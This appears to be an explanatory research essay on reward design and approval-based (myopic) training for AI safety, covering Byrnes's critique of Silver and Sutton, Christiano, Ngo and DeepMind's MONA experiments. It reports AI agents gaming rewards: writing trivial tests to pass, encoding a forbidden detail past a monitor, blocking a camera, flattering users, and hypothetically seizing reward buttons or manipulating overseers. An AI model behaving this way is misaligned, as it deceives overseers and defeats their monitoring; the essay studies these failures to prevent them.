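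A shorter horizon, such as fitness over the next hour, would remove much of the agent's reason to seize power. But it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes finds MONA too restrictive for the same reason. MONA is a DeepMind method that limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning.

### What Byrnes had to guess

Byrnes found the description of bi-level optimisation "a bit vague", so he supplied a mechanism and said clearly that it was a guess. Part of the critique therefore applies to his own reconstruction. The table separates his details from the original ones.

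| Part of the design | Silver and Sutton | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | A neural network that selects or combines signals | Weights on 100 inputs, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes |
| User feedback | Satisfaction level, and signs of concern or distress | Two big red buttons, "good" and "bad" |
| How feedback changes the reward | It "fine-tunes" the network | A small reinforcement learning algorithm inside the reward function picks the weights |
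| Source of the step count | Unstated, though a health agent elsewhere in the chapter connects to the user's wearables | A tracker that the agent can remove |
| Time allowed for learning Spanish | Unstated, though a language tutor elsewhere adapts over "months or even years" | Five years |

The tracker and the five years are fair readings of the chapter. The 100 weights are a bigger change, because a neural network can compute far more complicated functions of its inputs than a weighted sum can.

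Byrnes's central objection is to the set of rewards that feedback can select from, which he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward in the set would make a powerful agent dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help.

The logic is sound, but a few bad examples don't establish that every reward in the set is bad, and with a neural network the set is enormous. Byrnes comes closer with a more general argument in *Reward Function Design*, a post from December 2025. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A behaviorist penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught, so an agent that lies undetected loses no reward. This argument applies to Silver and Sutton's network, however many weights it has, because its only inputs are the agent's interactions with the user and the environment.

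The snake-pit objection also assumes the agent would pursue each reward to the end. But in the proposal the reward keeps changing, and an agent that spends a week on a bad one may do little harm before its user complains. The objection therefore depends on Byrnes's other claim, that a capable enough agent would prevent the complaint or the change. His footnote covers the alternative reading, in which human feedback is the only objective. He replies that the agent can still gain by forcing or modifying people to give more of it.

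### Silver, Sutton and the commenters

In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and called for an enormous amount of research. He imagined a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and which would change course when making paperclips started to distress people. Byrnes was glad that Silver recognised the problem, but replied that Silver hadn't explained what code would produce a system with that goal.

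Sutton replied publicly on X, and by 25 April 2025 Byrnes had added links to the reply and to his own answer. Sutton's wider views may explain why the missing reward function troubles him less. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable and even necessary. In a more recent talk, Sutton questioned why people already feared AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes pointed out that elsewhere in the same chapter Sutton reasons confidently about future AIs by thinking about their algorithms. The chapter also aims to show how users could steer an agent reliably, which requires a working reward whatever Sutton thinks about autonomy.

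One commenter wrote that a sympathiser of Silver's might concede that the sketch is insufficient but argue that researchers will be able to iterate before any AI can do irreparable damage. Whether they will have enough time to do so seems to be the main crux. If they do, a vague first version of the reward is acceptable, since most engineering starts that way. Byrnes named another crux, whether the problem has any solution that people could realistically implement.

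A different commenter thought that human feedback would fix the fitness and Spanish examples. The commenter argued that while an AI's values are forming, it is too weak to force anyone to approve of it, so any attempt earns a bad rating and it learns to dislike coercion. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is bad, but still discovers the occasional brilliant queen sacrifice, because a strong learner explores widely and can revise what it learned first.

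The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen in millions of practice games without real consequences, whereas an agent that tries to coerce its user is penalized and alarms the engineers. Byrnes's post contains a comparison that better supports the commenter. Many people avoid addictive drugs that would feel rewarding, because they judge the plan by what they have already learned to value, and the reward would come only after they took the drugs. An agent with a learned dislike of coercion might avoid it in the same way. Byrnes allows for this, as his list of cases in which experience doesn't correct an agent's values includes an agent that deliberately avoids certain situations.

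But the commenter wasn't defending the proposal, and expected the agent to learn a complicated stand-in for the reward that would generalise in alien ways in very new situations. On that view, pseudocode for the reward would leave out the most important thing, which is what the agent learns from it. Byrnes thinks an agent that keeps learning will usually correct such errors, unless it has done something irreversible or refuses to explore.

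In a third exchange, Byrnes had to supply the detail himself. A commenter argued that reward hacking might also stop developers from making AI very capable, since an agent that fakes its results is not much use. Byrnes replied that a developer could at least tie the reward to making money. The commenter objected that this was like a sketchy alignment plan, easy to describe but hard to implement. Byrnes then suggested a reward button, which a person would press only when sure that a plan had really worked. The commenter thought that relying on human graders would lose most of the value of automation, so Byrnes gave an example in which the AI does all the work of earning a billion dollars, and its owner presses the button only after a waiting period and a check of the bank account. Byrnes compared this to supplying an addict, and said the method would work until the AI could seize the button.

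### Could anyone meet the challenge?

Byrnes says he has no good plan himself and claims that nobody else does either. His counterexamples don't depend on having one, since a reader can find a flaw in a plan without knowing how to fix it. But if nobody can write a safe reward function, Silver and Sutton's failure to write one is poor evidence for his harsher accusation, in the same post, that they are "not actually trying".

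Reward functions are easy to write for games. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) observes that designers can often specify rewards accurately in very limited domains such as chess. *The Reward Problem*, a 2024 workshop paper, notes that Silver's own team needed only two brief sentences to describe the reward in its 2016 paper on Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program that can only place stones cannot tamper with the scoring.

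*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple sanity checks to peer-reviewed reward functions from leading venues and reports near-universal flaws. The result supports Byrnes's demand, because nobody could have run the checks on a reward that existed only as a description. It also suggests that careful people write bad rewards even for a fairly narrow task. Trial and error may not fix these rewards, since *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) traces misdesigned rewards to overfitting and invalid task specifications.

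*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no exact reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot is allowed to walk always left or always right, but must never mix the two. If both permitted behaviours earn the maximum reward, then a step either way is equally good at every position, so zigzagging earns the maximum too. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists for any task and environment stated precisely enough.

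Nobody has stated "support human well-being" that precisely, and Byrnes's challenge puts no limit on how powerful the agent is. An agent that can do anything can take over any measurement, so the critic knows before reading the proposal that a reward based on measurement will fail. Hibbard made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's objection in 2003. A fairer test would fix in advance what the agent can do and what counts as breaking the reward. Theorists have begun to ask questions of this sort, and *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* includes one about how close a reward must be to the intended one before maximising it is safe.

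Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because he regards the brain as a reinforcement learner with its own reward function, and some people are both highly capable and kind. He believes the parts of that reward function that produce compassion aren't behaviorist, because they respond to what a person is thinking. If he is right, a reward function based on the agent's thoughts as well as its behavior could meet his challenge, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

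Byrnes also made a much smaller request in the comments. He wrote that it would be "a big step in the right direction" if Silver simply said from now on that the reward was an unsolved problem. Barto, Sutton's fellow prizewinner, has already made that kind of admission. Asked about alignment in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he called it a non-trivial problem and said, "I don't have a prescription for it."

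### A field of reward function design

Byrnes had used the same method in 2023 on an architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which "intrinsic cost modules" do a job similar to a reward function's. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called LeCun's analysis of these modules, and Silver and Sutton's of rewards, "cursory and flawed". But he gave them credit for having a proposal at all, since most researchers in the area have none.

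Byrnes argues in the post that the reward function, a tiny piece of code, gets far too little attention. A program rewarded with +1 for winning at the board game Reversi and −1 for losing will learn to win, and swapping the signs will make it just as good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants researchers to work out which rewards would make an agent care about people, starting with how the brain does it, or to establish that no such reward exists.

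*Reward Function Design*, the companion post, offers concepts but no finished reward function. In one example, an animal's reward function penalises only the sight of a large spider, so the animal learns to avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If the thought that a spider is nearby also triggers the penalty, closing its eyes no longer helps. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way, so that a friend's suffering feels bad even when the friend is far away.

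Readers asked how the new field would differ from existing work, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. Byrnes answered that the field should be rich and include such ideas. One commenter doubted that any single number, however cleverly designed, could stay safe under heavy optimisation. Another suggested searching for good rewards by simulation. Byrnes repeated his snake pit analogy to argue that theorists first have to find a set of rewards that contains some good ones, although he agreed that the final settings would need experiments.

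When a commenter recommended some published goals for AIs that accept shutdown, Byrnes replied that designing a reward function "calls for executable code", while designing an AI's motivation usually produces a description in words. This distinction applies to many informal proposals. When designing a motivation does produce mathematics, the hard part tends to be left out, such as identifying which patterns inside a trained network represent a human or an off switch.

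In 2026 somebody did write something down. A commenter returned to the companion post to announce a satisfactory answer, a formula for an agent's attitude to resources such as money. In its standard form it is

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the amount of resources the agent has and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. (The comment leaves out the minus sign in the exponent. With a positive $\alpha$, that agent would prefer to have less, and a reader can catch such a mistake only because the formula is there to check.) The idea comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill.

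A short calculation shows the appeal. Suppose an AI can cooperate and receive a payment $s$ with probability $q$, or rebel and win an enormous prize with probability $p$, and that it otherwise gets nothing. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling is worth less than $p$ however large the prize. The AI will therefore cooperate if

$$q\,(1-e^{-\alpha s})\ \ge\ p$$

A modest payment can be enough when rebellion is unlikely to succeed. But if $p$ is as large as $q$, no payment guarantees cooperation, and $p$ might be close to 1 for a superintelligence. The commenter saw this difficulty and proposed raising $q$ by letting the AI draw its payments from an automated account.

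The formula doesn't answer Byrnes's question. The commenter would add it to whatever reward the AI already has, so an AI that doesn't care about people still wouldn't, though it would be less inclined to gamble on a takeover. That is a smaller claim than the commenter made, but it is the one Forethought makes when it calls risk aversion a line of defence to combine with others. Developers would also have to train risk aversion into a model. Within weeks, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, were studying whether a language model that learns caution in training stays cautious in situations the training didn't cover, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

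## When feedback is given: approval training from 2014 to 2026

Silver and Sutton didn't specify when users would report their satisfaction, although their safety claim depended on it. The same gap appears in an older idea, in which an overseer scores an AI system's actions one at a time instead of rewarding it for results. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the idea in a 2014 essay. Richard Ngo criticised it in 2020, and in 2025 a DeepMind team turned it into an algorithm and ran it. Much of the argument depended on whether the overseer scores an action before or after seeing its results.

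### Christiano's essay of 2014

Christiano was looking for an alternative to machines that pursue goals. If designers give such a machine a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. He imagined an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an approval-directed agent. If $M(s,a)$ is Hugh's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, Arthur chooses

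$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[M(s,a)\big]$$

At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh considers good, even if a stronger player could see that they lose. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected the mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a half-hearted job and somebody soon notices. Hugh could also begin with a weak AI and become a better judge as the AI improves, so nobody would have to evaluate the entire future of the world at the start.

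Christiano said little about how to obtain $M$ and warned that his details were only illustrative. He sketched several options, depending on the kind of AI available. Developers could ask a system that understands English what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. They could give a mathematical system a formal definition of Hugh's considered judgment. Or Arthur could learn $M$ from examples of Hugh's ratings, which is closest to how developers train models today. Christiano was less comfortable with this option and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

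The options the essay allows also differ in timing. In the English version, Hugh judges an action that Arthur hasn't taken yet. In the version that learns from examples, Hugh may rate any earlier moment, so he can wait to see how the action turned out.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995, and Arthur takes it.

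One reader objected that a powerful enough search would find an action whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. The answer in the thread was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions.

### Ngo turns approval into reward

By 2020 several safety proposals relied on myopic training, which trains each action only on its own immediate feedback and not on later rewards. Approval feedback suits this training because the overseer scores each action by how good they expect it to be, so the score already reflects the later consequences they foresee. Supporters hoped that an agent trained without later rewards wouldn't learn long schemes to get them.

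Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) disputed this with a short piece of algebra. Ordinary reinforcement learning can be understood through a quantity called $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. When $a$ leads to a new situation $s'$,

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets $\gamma$ to 0. Ngo started from the overseer's approval $M$ and looked for a reward that would make $Q$ equal to it. Putting $M$ in place of $Q$ and rearranging gives

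$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

The effect of this reward is easiest to see by adding it up over a whole sequence of actions. Most of the terms cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)=M(s_0,a_0)-\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\Big[\max_a M(s_t,a)-M(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The bracket is the amount by which a later action falls short of the most approved one. It is never negative, so the agent gets the highest total by taking the most approved action at every step. A myopic agent trained directly on $M$ would do the same. (The sum requires approval to stay within fixed limits and $\gamma$ to be below 1, or else a task that ends. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, noticed that the formula in the post had $\lambda$ where it needed $\gamma$.)

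A short training horizon doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour. For every set of approval scores, there is a long-horizon reward with the same best behaviour. Conversely, if an overseer's scores equal the long-run value $Q$ of a badly designed reward, a myopic agent will learn the same hacks as an ordinary one. Ngo added, and Shah agreed, that a myopically trained agent may still think far ahead, because it has to predict scores that depend on distant consequences.

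The conversion doesn't show that people can give both kinds of feedback equally well. Calculating $R$ requires first knowing $M$ for every action available in the next situation. Shah saw no reason to convert approval into reward, because approval already solves credit assignment (working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result) and the conversion would make the agent solve it again. Another commenter pointed out that an agent obeying random scores also maximises some reward, so the existence of an equivalent reward is no evidence of danger. Ngo himself noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its own training.

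### Before or after the results?

Ngo's other main complaint was that approval is harder to give than ordinary reward. Suppose an agent sends an email. An overseer who gives ordinary rewards can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalising the agent, and training will pass the credit back to the email. An overseer who gives approval has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea. AlphaGo could be trained with a simple rule for who had won. Ngo thought that training it on approval would have required people to understand the advantages of each move in advance, which would have delayed the program by years or decades.

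Shah replied that the overseer can wait until the agent finishes the task, then look at everything that happened and score each action separately. This makes the overseer's job much easier, but Ngo saw that it also gives up much of the protection. If an agent's first ten actions gradually trick the overseer into thinking that the eleventh situation is wonderful, an overseer who looks back from there will approve of all ten. Training will then reinforce them, just as ordinary training would have done by rewarding the last one. Supporters of approval training therefore couldn't claim both that it is safe because the overseer ignores results and that it is practical because the overseer can look at them.

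Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps shouldn't wait that many steps to give feedback, but he thought rewards go wrong in many other ways. For example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah argued that, in general, a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe worthwhile, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to.

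Ngo then added a note to his post saying that he had confused scoring an action after seeing its consequences with giving a reward later that training passes back to the action. Neither the 2014 essay nor the original version of the criticism had made this distinction. He used the term semi-myopia for training that looks only one step ahead while the overseer waits for the results, and he thanked Shah for pointing out the confusion.

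They still disagreed about overseers who give feedback before seeing the outcome. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is accurate, it will contain the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer, but if it is inaccurate, the overseer can't use it to judge the plan. Ngo doubted that an overseer's predictions could be detailed enough for supervising the construction of a rocket, down to the right nuts and bolts, without also being detailed enough to manipulate the overseer.

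This argument is strongest if the overseer always judges actions by forecasting their consequences. Shah thought that people mostly judge actions by habits and rules of thumb, for example when they reject killing one person to save five others with the organs. He also expected the overseer to be smarter than the agent, with help from methods such as amplification and debate, which use AI systems to strengthen a human judge. Ngo had also assumed a smarter overseer, and he thought the answer would depend on how such methods work in practice. In 2020, neither of them could cite an experiment.

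### A two-step example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the training schemes differ. A model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, which is scored on how many of those tests it passes. The model can write honest tests, which cover the whole problem and are hard to pass, or easy tests, which are correct but check so little that almost any program will pass them.

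| | Honest tests | Easy tests | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests, now | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| Score for the program, later | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Ordinary training on both scores | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | Easy tests |
| Myopic training, approval given before the results | 0.9 | 0.8 | Honest tests |
| Myopic training, approval that includes the later score | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | Easy tests |
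| Ordinary training on Ngo's converted reward | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | Honest tests |

The totals for ordinary training use $\gamma=1$, so later rewards count in full. Easy tests have the higher total whenever $0.8+\gamma$ exceeds $0.9+0.6\gamma$, which is true for any $\gamma$ above 0.25, so shortening the horizon a little wouldn't help. If the overseer waits for the program's score and adds it to the approval, the model again learns to write easy tests, even though it is still trained with a one-step horizon.

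The last row uses Ngo's formula, with each immediate score as the approval $M$. Honest tests earn 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and easy tests earn 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Ordinary training on these rewards favours honest tests, as Ngo proved it must. But the reward is odd because it penalises tests for making the next step easy, and an engineer probably wouldn't write it without already having the approval scores.

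The example also depends on the overseer slightly preferring honest tests. If the overseer finds easy tests more elegant and rates them 0.95, myopic training will also favour easy tests.

### MONA: the idea as an algorithm

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave approval training an exact form and tested it in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They published the paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Shah was the senior author, and the team thanked Ngo in the acknowledgements for conversations about failures of myopia.

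Until then the idea had spread partly by word of mouth. In a comment on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, Byrnes asked whether this was the same idea that the writer Holden Karnofsky had once explained to him, and that Karnofsky had probably got from Christiano. Shah confirmed that it was, and said he too had got it from Christiano, directly or through a colleague. Shah had wanted the paper to state the idea rigorously, identify where its safety benefits come from, and test them.

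The paper splits reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action gets a high reward. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that work only in combination, such as writing easy tests and then passing them. MONA targets the multi-step kind. An ordinary agent at step $i$ learns to maximise its current reward plus everything that follows:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)$$

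A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The paper also answers the question that the 2014 essay left open: $r^A$ must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The overseer may think for as long as they like, ask the agent to explain itself, or commission a research project, but they may not try the action and see.

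Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, for example by making a bad action look promising. They also prove that MONA produces the best possible agent if $r^A$ exactly equals the future reward such an agent would collect.

That second theorem is close to Ngo's equivalence. If an agent can collect the most reward by hacking, the approval described in the theorem will favour the hack. MONA therefore protects against the hack only if the overseer's forecast leaves it out, because the overseer either didn't think of it or wouldn't want it.

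### Three environments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, chosen because ordinary training would probably teach the agent to cheat in them. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

The coding environment resembles the two-step example. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote the program. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs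 did better on the good tests. The comparison used ten training runs of each method.

In the loan environment, a model summarised invented loan applications and accepted or rejected each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that a personal detail the model wasn't supposed to use would predict the right decision. After ordinary training, the model wrote summaries that conveyed the detail indirectly, without triggering an automatic monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only that detail in the applications. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the detail.

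In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode after the first box, but an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score twice. The researchers varied the number of steps that training looked ahead. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, prevented it. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

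These results count against Ngo's conclusion that myopic training had no clear safety benefit. His theorem guarantees that some long-horizon reward would have produced the same good behaviour, but the reward the researchers wrote produced hacking unless they shortened the horizon. The results don't answer his complaint about the drawbacks of myopic training, because nobody had to judge an action whose benefits were hard to foresee. Two of the tasks took only two steps, and in the grid task the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already did the task properly.

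The team also worked hard to make the cheating appear. Gemini was already so good at programming that they prompted it to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. A fourth environment, an auction in which two agents might collude, gave inconclusive results because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

A mistake in a loan experiment showed how hard it is to guess which training details matter. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model gained reward for mentioning the forbidden detail openly, yet it still conveyed the detail indirectly. They think Gemini already tended not to mention such things before this training. The starting model therefore seems to have mattered more than the penalty, which had seemed essential.

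### What happens when the overseer looks at results

Another test, in the loan environment, bears on the point Ngo and Shah argued over. The researchers changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training could no longer alter, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the quality of the decision as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead.

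Reward hacking came back, as the model learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use the forbidden detail without being told it. This supports Ngo's objection to semi-myopia, since an overseer who scores actions by their results brings back the incentive that short-sighted training was meant to remove. This was one test in one environment, and it used a simulated continuation rather than a person looking back over real events. But a person would have had the same reason to approve of the summary, as long as the decision looked right and they didn't notice the signal.

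Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval on a rough scale from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Very safe, but the agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Still quite safe; the main experiments used this |
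| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or for real, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Removes only hacks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish for real and repeats the usual calculation | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

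The prediction market shows how easily this detail is missed. Farquhar and colleagues listed it in the blog post as a permitted source of approval, since traders bet before the action happens. A commenter objected that traders might correctly guess that a plan will produce a good-looking result without anyone understanding why. The reply confirmed that individual people would no longer understand the agent's strategy, and cited the paper's warning about this. About three months later, the team advised against using highly accurate predictors in this way. The rule "don't use real outcomes" was slightly too weak, because a good enough forecast of an outcome creates much the same incentive as the outcome itself.

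In another comment, Shah relaxed the rule. Someone had asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, and worried that the agent would learn actions that impress the judge but achieve nothing. Shah said he would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. He also suggested treating perhaps a hundred small actions, such as clicks, as one step. MONA already had a published algorithm and three sets of experiments, but Shah added these two details about timing in response to a practical question.

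### A reproduction in 2026

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) returned to the grid environment, for which DeepMind had released code and data. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, wanted to know what happens when approval comes from a trained model instead of an ideal source.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | DeepMind's released data |
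| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | DeepMind's released data |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | Heath's pilot run |

Only the last row comes from new training. Heath took the results in the other two rows from DeepMind's published data, which confirms that they match the paper's account but doesn't test whether a new run would reproduce them. Heath separately reran an exact calculation method on the published version of the grid.

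The learned overseer was two simple classifiers trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it usually failed to do the task.

That result is hard to interpret because Heath's pilot runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that has learned very little can't carry out a hack that takes several moves. Longer training might have produced a competent, honest agent, or it might have brought the hacking back. Heath acknowledges this and suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

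Another limitation of the design is that someone has to label examples of play as intended or hacked to train the classifiers. This is easy when the only hack is a box in front of a camera, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack. The ideal approval needs no labels, but only because the researchers could compute it from a solution they already had. So the 99.9% result shows that an agent can follow excellent approval, but not that anyone could supply such approval for a task whose solution they don't know.

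### What MONA doesn't solve

MONA does nothing about single-step reward hacking. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one step, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it, though a penalty for long programs made it a poor strategy there. A chatbot that flatters a user within a single reply is doing something similar. When people rate each reply in a conversation separately, training is already fairly close to MONA, and it still rewards flattery.

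Designers therefore have to choose how much an agent can do in one step. An overseer can easily judge a single click but may have trouble seeing its purpose. If a step is a week's work, the agent can carry out an entire scheme within it, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and admit that this may be short for a very powerful agent. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and do less damage, which seems plausible for clicks but less so for sending money or publishing a program.

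The lost performance that worried Ngo is also real. Against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have taught it. The agent can still outperform its overseer to some extent, because judging a good plan is often easier than inventing one and the agent can work faster. But it has no incentive to learn a strategy whose merits the overseer can't see, whether that strategy is a hack or a real improvement.

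In 2025 the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. When a commenter asked why companies weren't already using it if it worked, Shah answered that it usually lowers the measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. He also said the core team had moved on to other work, and he hoped others would test the method on more realistic tasks. The paper leaves the question of which kind of approval best balances safety and ability to future work.

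MONA removes a reason for training to produce long-term schemes, but it can't guarantee that a trained agent won't have any. An agent may acquire goals that differ from its reward, reason about its own situation, and take a single step that commits its later selves to a plan. The blog post traces this concern largely to Ngo's essay. Ngo argued that an agent able to tamper with its training would probably do so because it already wanted to, rather than because it had stumbled on the reward by chance. If so, the timing of feedback matters less than what the agent has learned to want, which depends partly on its training examples and how it generalises from them.

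## Training data, and behaviour outside it

Many informal proposals amount to training an AI system on good examples. Hibbard wanted experts to label happy faces, and a present-day author is more likely to want exemplary answers to difficult questions. Either way, an engineer has to know which examples to collect and who decides that they are good. To support its safety claim, a proposal must also give a reason to expect that what the system learns will carry over to cases nobody can check. In two forum threads, readers asked authors for these details.

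### A million good volunteers

The forum post *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?* asks whether a language model, which learns to extrapolate from text, could be trained on a dataset that leads to good outcomes no matter who uses the model. It concludes that this probably can't work. If the dataset contains instructions for building a nuclear weapon, a bad actor can ask for them. And if people ever want the model to provide such instructions, perhaps to stop an asteroid, a bad actor can feed it the opening words of that answer and let it continue.

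A commenter replied that bad actors were too hard a problem to start with, because nobody knew which dataset would work even for well-meaning users. The author then asked what a million good people should be told to make if they volunteered to write and check the data.

The commenter didn't know, but guessed that the volunteers should make a dataset whose labels are easiest to predict by imitating a well-intentioned human, because there is some evidence that neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple rules. The commenter also saw that mistaken labels would cause the same trouble here as for Hibbard's recogniser, because the rule that best fits such labels is to say what people believe.

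A little algebra, which the commenter didn't use, shows when this happens. Suppose the volunteers mark $n$ statements true or false, and a shared misconception makes them wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$. A model that favours simple rules behaves roughly as if it were choosing the rule $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\text{errors}(f)+\lambda\,C(f)$$

where $C(f)$ is the rule's complexity and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference for simplicity. A truthful rule disagrees with $n\varepsilon$ of the labels, and a rule that repeats what people believe disagrees with none. The model will therefore learn the truthful rule only if

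$$n\varepsilon<\lambda\,\big[C(f_{\text{belief}})-C(f_{\text{truth}})\big]$$

Only the left side grows with the dataset. Careless slips matter much less, because no simple rule predicts them. A million volunteers would average out the slips but reinforce any mistake most of them share.

### "Could you give a concrete example?"

Another commenter in the thread was more hopeful, and argued that a model that generalises better will also be better aligned, as long as it can't tamper with the data about human values. They wanted to build on pretraining from human feedback, which scores training text for how acceptable it is while the model is still learning to predict words.

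A reader asked what data the commenter had in mind and requested a concrete example with a training scheme. The commenter answered that this was outside their expertise, and that they were aiming for "something like a possibility proof" and leaving the implementation to others. But a possibility proof has to produce the dataset or show that one must exist, and the commenter had done neither.

The commenter's one hint was to use more data and include words such as freedom, justice and alignment. The reader doubted that text full of such words would be enough, and suggested that the commenter might have meant text that a model can predict well only by learning how the things people care about work in the real world. That is a better specification, but neither of them described such text.

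The reader had more success against a different claim, that an AI can't hack people if it deals with them only through a simple, well-understood interface. The reader replaced the AI with the hacker group Anonymous and the people with a web server, and the resulting claim was obviously false. The commenter admitted overclaiming and narrowed the claim to say that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't alter that dataset. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what the model will learn from the data.

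### The judge who picks the wrong essay

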